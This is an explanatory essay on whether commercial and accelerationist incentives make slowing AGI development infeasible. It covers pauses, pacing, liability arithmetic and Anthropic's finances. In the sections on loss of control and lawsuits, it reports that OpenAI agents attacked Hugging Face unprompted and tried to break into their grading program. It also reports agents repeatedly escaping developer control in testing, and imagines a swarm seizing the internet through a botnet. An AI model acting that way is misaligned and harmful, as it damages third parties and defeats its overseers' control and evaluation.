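# Is slowing AGI development infeasible? The argument from commercial and accelerationist interests

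## What slowing AGI development means, and who would have to slow

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it. Many people, including some at those companies, want development to slow because they doubt that anyone yet knows how to keep such systems safe. A common reply is that slowing must fail because companies, investors and believers in fast technological progress all gain from speed, and will keep gaining until AI is so capable that it is too late to stop. The strength of this reply depends on what "slowing" means, which varies greatly between proposals, and on who would have to do it.

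Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. It would come after AGI, perhaps soon after, and it needs a separate name because some campaigners want to ban only superintelligence. In September 2026 President Trump renamed AI as a whole "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), so in official American usage the term can also cover simple systems such as spam filters.

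Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their day. In 2026 these are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms trying to catch up. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns by trial and reward to solve problems, write code and behave as a useful assistant. Both stages require computing power, or "compute", which is the number of calculations a developer can run. This depends mainly on how many specialised chips the developer has and for how long. Outsiders can count compute more easily than talent or ideas, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, house and power.

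AI has lately become an input too, since models now do part of the research that produces the next models. As their share grows, progress can speed itself up, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and how a developer divides its compute.

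### Why anyone wants to slow

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, named the usual dangers of loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. He added that commercial competition can make all of them worse.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended, and that they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Amodei's example was an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more skilled swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

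AI can harm people even when it does exactly what its users want. One way is misuse, in which a person asks for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and the model provides it. Another is disruption, in which AI takes over tasks faster than workers can retrain and legislatures can write rules.

Slowing down alone removes none of these dangers, so anyone who asks for more time has to explain how it would be used. Amodei thinks early calls for a pause failed to do this. The models of 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. But the campaigners of 2023 did have uses for the time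 in mind, including shared safety protocols and new regulators, and neither required a dangerous model to experiment on.

### From less funding to a permanent ban

In December 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, set out what she meant by slowing, and her definition is a good place to start because it is so broad. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counted any of three things:

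1. reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as would happen if funding declined;
2. moving effort from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes into other work;
3. halting categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, which for some systems might mean for good.

A rule can slow AGI development even if that is not its aim. For example, requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they build it counts as slowing, because meeting the requirement takes time.

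A drop in funding slows AGI development by delaying safe and unsafe projects alike. It can happen without any decision about safety, for instance when investors lose confidence in AI companies' profits. Most of the proposals people argue over are more selective.

The best-known proposal is a pause of fixed length. In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week earlier. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. Research in general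 would continue but shift toward making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, which is the same shift of effort that Grace describes. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

Grace's list does not include a halt that ends on a set date. A six-month halt would end whether or not anyone had learned how to make the next model safe. The letter partly allows for this by asking for "at least" six months. It also sets a condition with no date attached, that powerful systems should be developed only when people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

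A conditional pause lasts until somebody meets the condition. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 134,015 signatures by the institute's own count, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The length of such a pause depends heavily on who judges whether the condition has been met. If scientists never agree, the pause becomes a permanent ban in practice. Grace allowed for that outcome for inherently unsafe systems, but a ban intended from the start to be permanent is a different and rarer demand. She reports a common objection to slowing that is aimed at this rarer demand, which is that surely nobody proposes to go without powerful AI forever.

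Pacing, the newest term, means continuing development at a limited rate so that safety work can keep up. Jasmine Wang coined it while at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after the company fired them. The term spread in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option of gaining time. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

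Amodei's version goes further. He defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align their models (make them do what people intend) and add safeguards, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. A sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same passage argued for slowing down. A person can consistently think a pause hopeless and pacing practicable, so an argument against one does not automatically succeed against the other.

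The line between the two is less clear than Amodei's wording suggests. Holding a pace requires some measure of capability, and in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text that actually comes next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely continuations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how the scheme would work. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

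If a developer reaches a limit and its monitoring is not good enough, it has to wait, whether for a month or for five years. A pacing scheme of this kind is a series of conditional pauses, most of which its designers hope will take no time at all. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued for something similar in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

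What slows also depends on the measure chosen. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore comply with a limit on pretraining loss and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

### Limits on training and limits on release

A government or a company can restrict the training of a model or its release. The open letter of 2023 concerned training. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. Under a limit on release, a developer may train any model it likes, but the model must pass some test before customers can use it. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for something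 close to this in September 2026. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) quotes her calling for a national law that requires testing of frontier models and includes the power to block the most advanced ones if they prove unsafe.

Release limits work best against misuse, since a criminal cannot easily misuse a model that only its developer can run. They do much less to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a rule about sales would not have stopped them. Release limits also do not prevent recursive self-improvement, because a model can speed up research inside the company for months before any customer sees it. This is why Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company, to examine training processes as well as finished models.

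Disclosure laws are meant to let the public see developers' safety procedures, tests and most serious incidents. They don't restrict training or release, so a company that files its reports on time can still develop AI as fast as it likes. Amodei recounted in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported several such laws, in California, New York and Illinois.

### The debate since 2022

When Grace wrote her essay, even people who feared that AI might kill everyone mostly dismissed slowing it, in her experience, and she devoted much of her argument to showing that restraint is ordinary, with examples from vaccines to human cloning. The open letter made the idea public three months later. Its signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*), and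 more than 31,000 people eventually signed. No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". For the next three years most of the pressure came from outside the industry. Pressure from within followed, first in the employees' statement of July 2026 and then on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

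### Whose choices set the pace

No single party sets the speed of AI development. Grace lists ways to slow it, most of them undramatic: researchers can decline to work on it, funders can move their money elsewhere, labs can publish less of the research that helps other labs, and regulators or sellers can reduce the supply of compute. Each of these parties also has something to gain from faster development.

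Frontier developers decide how large a model to train and when to begin the next one. Being early brings them customers, revenue, recruits and influence, and the influence matters even to a company whose motive is safety. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull other developers toward responsible practices more strongly when it leads, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Chip makers, above all Nvidia, supply the processors and sell more of them as training runs grow. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft put the processors into data centres and rent them out, so faster development lets them rent out their capacity sooner. These roles overlap a good deal. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major buyer of data-centre capacity from Musk, whose own company trains rival models.

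Investors fund most AGI development years before it makes a profit, if it ever does. The sooner a developer has a more capable product to sell, the sooner its shares are worth more than investors paid for them.

Governments want economic growth and military strength, and they do not want a rival country to have better AI systems. OpenAI's leaders wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable AI. At the White House in September 2026, Trump agreed to a voluntary accord with the heads of the large AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Governments can also slow AGI development selectively. Heck's wish list included blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese developers but not American ones.

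Researchers gain pay and reputation, and many find the problem itself compelling. Grace mentions how hard it is to feel that one should not work out how minds function well enough to build one. She also mentions a more personal motive. Some people expect advanced AI to bring very long and healthy lives, and a delay that makes no difference to posterity could mean that they die just before a cure arrives. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes of feeling that urgency. He still signed the employees' statement in July, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

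## The argument that slowing is infeasible, premise by premise

Every party that helps to set the pace of AI development has something to gain from speed. Some people conclude from this convergence of interests that any attempt at slowing will fail. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. Each gain in AI capability is worth more money than the last, and this remains true until AI is close to superintelligence.
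2. Companies, investors and accelerationists (people who believe that technological progress, AI above all, should go faster and face as little restraint as possible) therefore all want speed, and if one of them stops, another takes its place.
3. Together they can defeat or outlast any attempt to restrain them.
4. Their interests turn against speed only when too little time remains.

If all four premises hold, slowing will fail. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. But a person can doubt this argument and still expect slowing to fail, because rivalry between governments could defeat a slowdown even if every company wanted one. Many people who think slowing is hopeless base that view as much on competition with China as on the pursuit of profit.

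### The case for each premise, and what would count against it

Capability is worth money because a more capable model can do more of a paid job. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without workers. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and expect AI that replaces workers to be far more competitive than AI that assists them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has boasted of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that restraint is very difficult.

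Premise 1 would look weak if customers stopped paying for extra capability while AI was still well short of superintelligence. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) gives a small hint of this, reporting that advisers are steering many businesses toward cheaper, less capable models for now. If that lasted, developers would be paying for training runs whose results few people wanted to buy.

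The "therefore" in premise 2 holds only for companies and investors, because accelerationists want speed on principle and could still want it if AI lost money. The claim about replacement is easier to defend. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) write, "If Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would continue." Anthropic, Amodei's company, has similarly said that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

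But a company may race without wanting to. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off slowing together. A company in that position should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, while a company that simply wants speed should fight it. So the best test of premise 2 is how developers respond to a proposed limit on all of them. Amodei's outline for a law, published in November 2026, includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If most developers lobbied for such limits, or if one slowed down alone and kept its customers and investors, premise 2 would be hard to defend.

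The word "outlast" matters in premise 3 because companies don't need to win every fight if they can wait for a moratorium to expire or for a new government to repeal a law. Barnett and colleagues support this with two historical examples. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its attempts at control collapsed within five years. The AI industry is also unusually important to the economy. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a decision that hurts these companies would probably hurt the whole economy, and few politicians want to be responsible for that.

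As worded, premise 3 is the easiest of the four to refute, because it covers *any* attempt. One binding limit that the industry opposed and that lasted long enough to matter would refute it. The weaker claim that the industry usually wins is harder to refute, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

Premise 4 is that AI companies' owners will turn against speed too late. They would lose along with everyone else if AI escaped human control, so at some point their interests should favor slowing down. The premise holds if the time between that point and the moment when nobody can stop AI any more is shorter than the time people need to agree on a slowdown and enforce it. An early scare lengthens the first period. Preparation shortens the second, which was the point of the employees' statement of July 2026.

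In September 2026, the leaders of rival developers backed Amodei's call to slow down. This was only a partial test of premise 4, because nobody had yet built superintelligence. If these companies do slow down early enough to matter, premise 4 is false. If they only talk about it, premise 4 may still be true, because a company can call for restraint and also find it profitable to race.

### Four meanings of "infeasible"

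In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They distinguish whether any hard constraint rules the outcome out, which is a yes-or-no question, from how likely success is given the soft constraints, which is a matter of degree. A law of physics is a hard constraint, while a profit motive is a soft one, since people sometimes act against it. In arguments about AI, "infeasible" can mean impossible or unlikely, but it can also mean that slowing would require giving up too much or that it would not last.

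Slowing is impossible if nothing anyone could do would bring it about. Premise 3 supports the claim that slowing is impossible in this sense if we take "any attempt" literally, but premise 1 does not. A company that would earn an extra billion dollars by training its next model in March can still wait until September and forgo the money.

Saying that slowing is unlikely concedes that it is possible. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that getting companies and countries to slow could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow did sign those treaties, so the comparison suggests that slowing would be difficult rather than impossible. The weaker version of premise 3 also leaves slowing possible. If the industry defeats nine attempts in ten, any one attempt will probably fail, but the chance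 that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true figure would probably be lower because attempts opposed by the same lobbyists would not be fully independent.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to be claiming that slowing AI is impossible when he ruled out a moratorium, saying it would hand China the advantage. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports the remark and credits it to Reuters. But losing an advantage is a sacrifice, which someone who feared AI more than China might accept. Premise 1 supports this third sense of infeasibility, since delay means giving up more as each gain in capability becomes more valuable. Large losses do not by themselves make slowing unlikely, because they may not fall on the people who decide, such as legislators, whose salaries stay the same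 when an AI company's shares fall.

A slowdown is unstable if it can begin but will not last, because each participant gains by breaking it. Premise 2's claim about replacement supports the view that a slowdown would be unstable, but it does not show that slowing costs too much. If all developers slowed equally, none would lose customers to a faster rival, and Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Premise 4, if anything, counts against instability, because few participants would want to break a slowdown that began after everyone's interests had come to favor slowing, though it might come too late.

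Amodei mixes these senses of "infeasible." When he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026, he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is mainly about the harm of falling behind, and the other two are reasons not to want a pause. None of them shows that a pause could not happen. He even says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was out of reach.

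Amodei has also changed his mind about what is feasible. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei described even substantial slowing as "fundamentally untenable" and saw a path only to "a slight moderation". By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. Pacing may be the slight moderation he had in mind in January. But he gave two new reasons for it, the Hugging Face attack and AI's faster progress since the summer. If events could change his judgement in eight months, it was not a judgement about hard constraints.

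### Undesirable, useless or inevitable

People often combine the infeasibility argument with the claim that slowing would be bad. Barnett and colleagues openly argue that full automation is coming whatever anyone does, and that it is desirable because it could bring medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives. These claims are independent. Someone could think slowing would be harmful but quite easy, and would then have good reason to campaign against it. A company that spends heavily to defeat a restriction presumably thinks the restriction might otherwise pass.

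Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects to the usefulness of slowing AI rather than its feasibility, although the two objections sound similar. It argues that the strategy of slowing AI through regulation "cannot possibly work" because slower development would not lead to more care or wiser decisions. This objection would apply even to a slowdown that went exactly as planned.

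Technological inevitability is the view that technology follows a fixed path whatever people choose. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite a version known as Gabor's Law, which holds that people eventually make everything that is technologically possible. The law sets no date, so it cannot be used to predict how fast AI will develop. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because a believer can say that any unbuilt technology will be built later. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane do not seem to treat the law as settled, since they also describe technical progress as "a regulated construction" and not a straight line.

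Barnett and colleagues offer more substantial evidence. They point out that inventors who have never heard of each other often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Aztec and Spanish societies developed apart, yet both had irrigation, currency and officials to administer taxes. On this view, each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon makes the next one.

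This is good evidence for the claim about replacement in premise 2, because it suggests that removing one inventor rarely makes much difference, but it is much weaker evidence about speed. The same essay estimates that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If capable models follow so closely behind the compute they need, anyone who can delay the compute can probably delay the models. Barnett and his co-authors say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it, but they concede that barriers can "delay the inevitable", and delay is what someone who wants ten more years of safety research is seeking.

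A person can therefore accept that AGI will arrive eventually and still think slowing feasible. Slowing might also fail even if technology has no fixed path, simply because today's AI companies are very powerful. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the founders of Mechanize, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies come first. Karpf agrees that emerging technologies develop toward whatever makes money, but insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation helps to decide what makes money. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the prominent debates about AI's future as largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. That description fits the dispute over inevitability well but the four premises less well, because people can observe sales, lobbying and when a company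 changes its mind.

### Whether predicting failure helps to cause it

Critics suspect that the infeasibility argument is partly self-fulfilling. The essay *What if we just didn't build AGI?* complains that people in certain circles take AGI's arrival for granted and discuss only when it will come, how disruptive it will be and whether we can align it. People who think this way have little reason to design a treaty or work out how to verify a pause, and without that work a slowdown is harder to achieve.

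Expectations can also directly determine whether developers slow down. Five developers might each be willing to slow down if they expect at least three of the others to do so. If all five expect the effort to fail, none of them slows, and if all five expect it to succeed, they all do, even though their interests are the same in both cases. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, these expectations wouldn't matter, because each developer does better by racing whatever the others do. Martin uses the term "prisoner's dilemma", but he describes companies that want some assurance before they slow down, which is closer to the five-developer case. He also reports a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will sooner or later invent whatever is possible. If he is right on both counts, this fatalism is one of the obstacles to slowing down.

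In the January essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The same worry seems to apply to his remark, in the same essay, that substantial slowing was untenable. thezvi also objects that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if needed.

Some critics also suspect a motive. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, guesses that people who have staked their careers, fortunes and status on making human labour worthless will work hard "to not see the choice". The founders of Mechanize end their essay by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. But a motive for believing something doesn't make it false, and people outside the frontier companies believe it too. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Das, "You cannot stop these models from getting better", citing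 business pressure and the chance that China would go ahead if the United States stopped.

Expecting failure can also lead people to seek a remedy. In the same January essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei predicted that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risk of losing control of AI. He concluded that "the only solution is legislation".

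## Whether more capable AI stays profitable until it becomes dangerous

Premise 1 is that AI becomes more profitable as it becomes more capable, until it is close to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for some twenty years that advanced AI could kill everyone, described in a 2023 interview how this trend might end. He recalled that Manhattan Project physicists worried an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air, but went ahead after correctly calculating that this was extremely unlikely. He compared AI to nuclear weapons that people can make out of laundry detergent. These weapons "spit out gold up until they get large enough" and then ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate beforehand what size that is.

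The owner of such a bomb gets no warning from the gold, because output rises with every increase in size, and someone who watches only the gold will always want a bigger bomb. Yudkowsky also distinguished using a bomb from building one. He said people could run the ChatGPT of 2023 as often as they liked, because running it did not make it any smarter. That argument is weaker now, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had already built. But the distinction still helps to define a developer's incentive to build the next model, which is the extra money it would bring on top of what the present models would go on earning.

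Premise 1 is also stronger than the infeasibility argument requires. Each gain in capability only has to earn the developer more than it costs, not be worth more than the last gain. Whether it does depends on which costs the developer has to pay.

### Who pays for a disaster

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money, while people downstream lose their fish. The law can correct this by making the polluter pay for the damage, but it cannot take more than the polluter has. Limited liability also protects shareholders, who can lose what they paid for their shares but not their other assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might award, and such a company has too little reason to be careful.

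Suppose, purely for illustration, that the next model will earn its developer $50 billion. With probability *p*, it will also cause a disaster that costs the world $20 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the United States produces in a year. The developer is worth $1 trillion, so it can lose at most that much. In billions of dollars, its expected gain is 50 − 1,000*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 5%. For the whole world, including the developer, the expected gain is 50 − 20,000*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 0.25%.

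| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain | World's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $49 billion | $30 billion |
| 1% | $40 billion | −$150 billion |
| 5% | $0 | −$950 billion |
| 10% | −$50 billion | −$1,950 billion |

If the risk is between 0.25% and 5%, going ahead will, on average, benefit the developer but harm the world. Because the developer bears only a twentieth of the loss, it can accept twenty times as much risk as the world should.

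The example leaves out the users, who usually get more from a product than they pay for it. If they gained $150 billion beyond the price, the total benefit would be $200 billion and the world's limit would rise to 1%. It would reach the developer's 5% only if users gained $950 billion from a single model. If the model came a year late, the world would lose only a year's use of it and would gain whatever reduction in risk that year's safety work achieved. A wait that costs $50 billion is worthwhile for the world if it lowers *p* by more than a quarter of a percentage point, but for the developer only if it lowers *p* by more than five points.

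The table also leaves out the owners' lives. A disaster that killed everyone would kill shareholders and executives, and no cap on liability would help them. That should make them far more cautious than the table suggests, provided they believe in the danger and think that holding back would reduce it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His estimate covers AI as a whole rather than Anthropic's next model. A developer that expects rivals to cause the same disaster anyway will not think that stopping alone can save anyone, including itself.

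Many shareholders in AI companies also have large investments elsewhere. A pension fund with shares in every large business would lose much more in a $20 trillion disaster than its AI shares are worth, so it ought to vote for caution. Its vote would have little effect at Anthropic, where a single share owned by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

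How badly limited liability distorts the decision depends on the size of the disaster. Amodei worried in September that a swarm of AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for that on paper, so a strict liability law would give it roughly the right incentive. In practice its market value would collapse on the day of the disaster. OpenAI was looking for investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu reported, but a valuation is not money in the bank. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, by the reckoning of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

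### The money at stake

Anthropic's accounts show the incentive in unusual detail, because the company had to publish them before it could sell shares to the public. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, treated as a disappointment. By Mowshowitz's figures, revenue still grew 45% in three months, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year.

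Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers care a lot about which model is currently best, and a developer that falls behind sees the effect within a quarter. This supports the claim that capability pays. But the customers were rewarding a lead over rivals, and no developer would lose its lead if all of them slowed equally.

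Costs have grown as well. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributed the change from a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million to a third-quarter loss largely to spending on short-term compute. The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That loss is probably not disastrous, since much of it likely came from the accounting effect that Mowshowitz uses to explain an earlier recorded loss of about $80 billion: as Anthropic's value rose, it had to revalue notes that were due to become shares. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out.

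Anthropic's spending commitments are a better guide to the pressure on the company. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, and EconoTimes reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Together these equal more than fifteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, points out that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage quickly. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could default on others, have to repay debt early and lose access to computing infrastructure.

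Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for the compute it has ordered, but it can grow without training a new model. The same chips can often train a new model or run existing ones for customers. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its need for compute in the past. When compute is short, moving a chip from training to serving customers brings in revenue immediately. A surplus would instead encourage training, because idle chips earn nothing and a developer can train on them at little extra cost.

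### Selling shares in a possible catastrophe

On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher that day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). In its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to potential shareholders, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, by Mills's count.

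In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle such a risk. The risk of extinction hardly affects what a share is worth to an investor who cares only about returns. If everyone dies, the shares are worthless, but so are the bonds, houses and cash the investor could have held instead. On financial grounds alone, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% should therefore pay about the same for a share as someone who puts it at zero. A careful buyer would pay less, however, if the risk were of a disaster that markets would survive.

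So the success of the sale suggests that a developer can call its own technology a possible threat to humanity and still raise enormous sums. Anyone who expects investors to be scared off as AI grows more dangerous has to explain this. The sale is poor evidence, though, that investors think AI is safe.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company told the rest of the public little about the risks to them. This is another example of the externality, because securities law exists to inform people who buy shares and does not entitle others who bear the risk to a prospectus.

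Anthropic's legal form partly corrects this. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. The directors therefore have more legal room than most directors to give up profit for safety.

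Mowshowitz doubts that they will use it. He thinks Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will do the rest of its pacing only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This weakens the hope that more capable AI will stop being profitable before it becomes dangerous, because the capability gain Anthropic most wants for commercial reasons is the one Amodei's proposed speed limits would restrain. Mills reports that the company also concedes that its models may improve faster than it can develop and test the matching safety measures.

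### Lawsuits and insurance

A court can make a company pay for part of an externality. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceiving people about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. He also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry, and says it answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and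 other incidents*). OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per proven violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every person whom a misleading promise reached, a million people would mean $5 billion. Bonta's other demands may matter more. He is seeking any profits from the alleged violations and binding orders to stop them. The case could slow development directly if OpenAI had to satisfy a judge about its safeguards before running certain tests. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

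In an earlier case, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, some of it from its own funds, Semafor reported when a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval. That was nearly 5% of all the money Anthropic had raised by then. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, the company takes in that much in about eight days, so legal costs would have to grow very fast to keep up.

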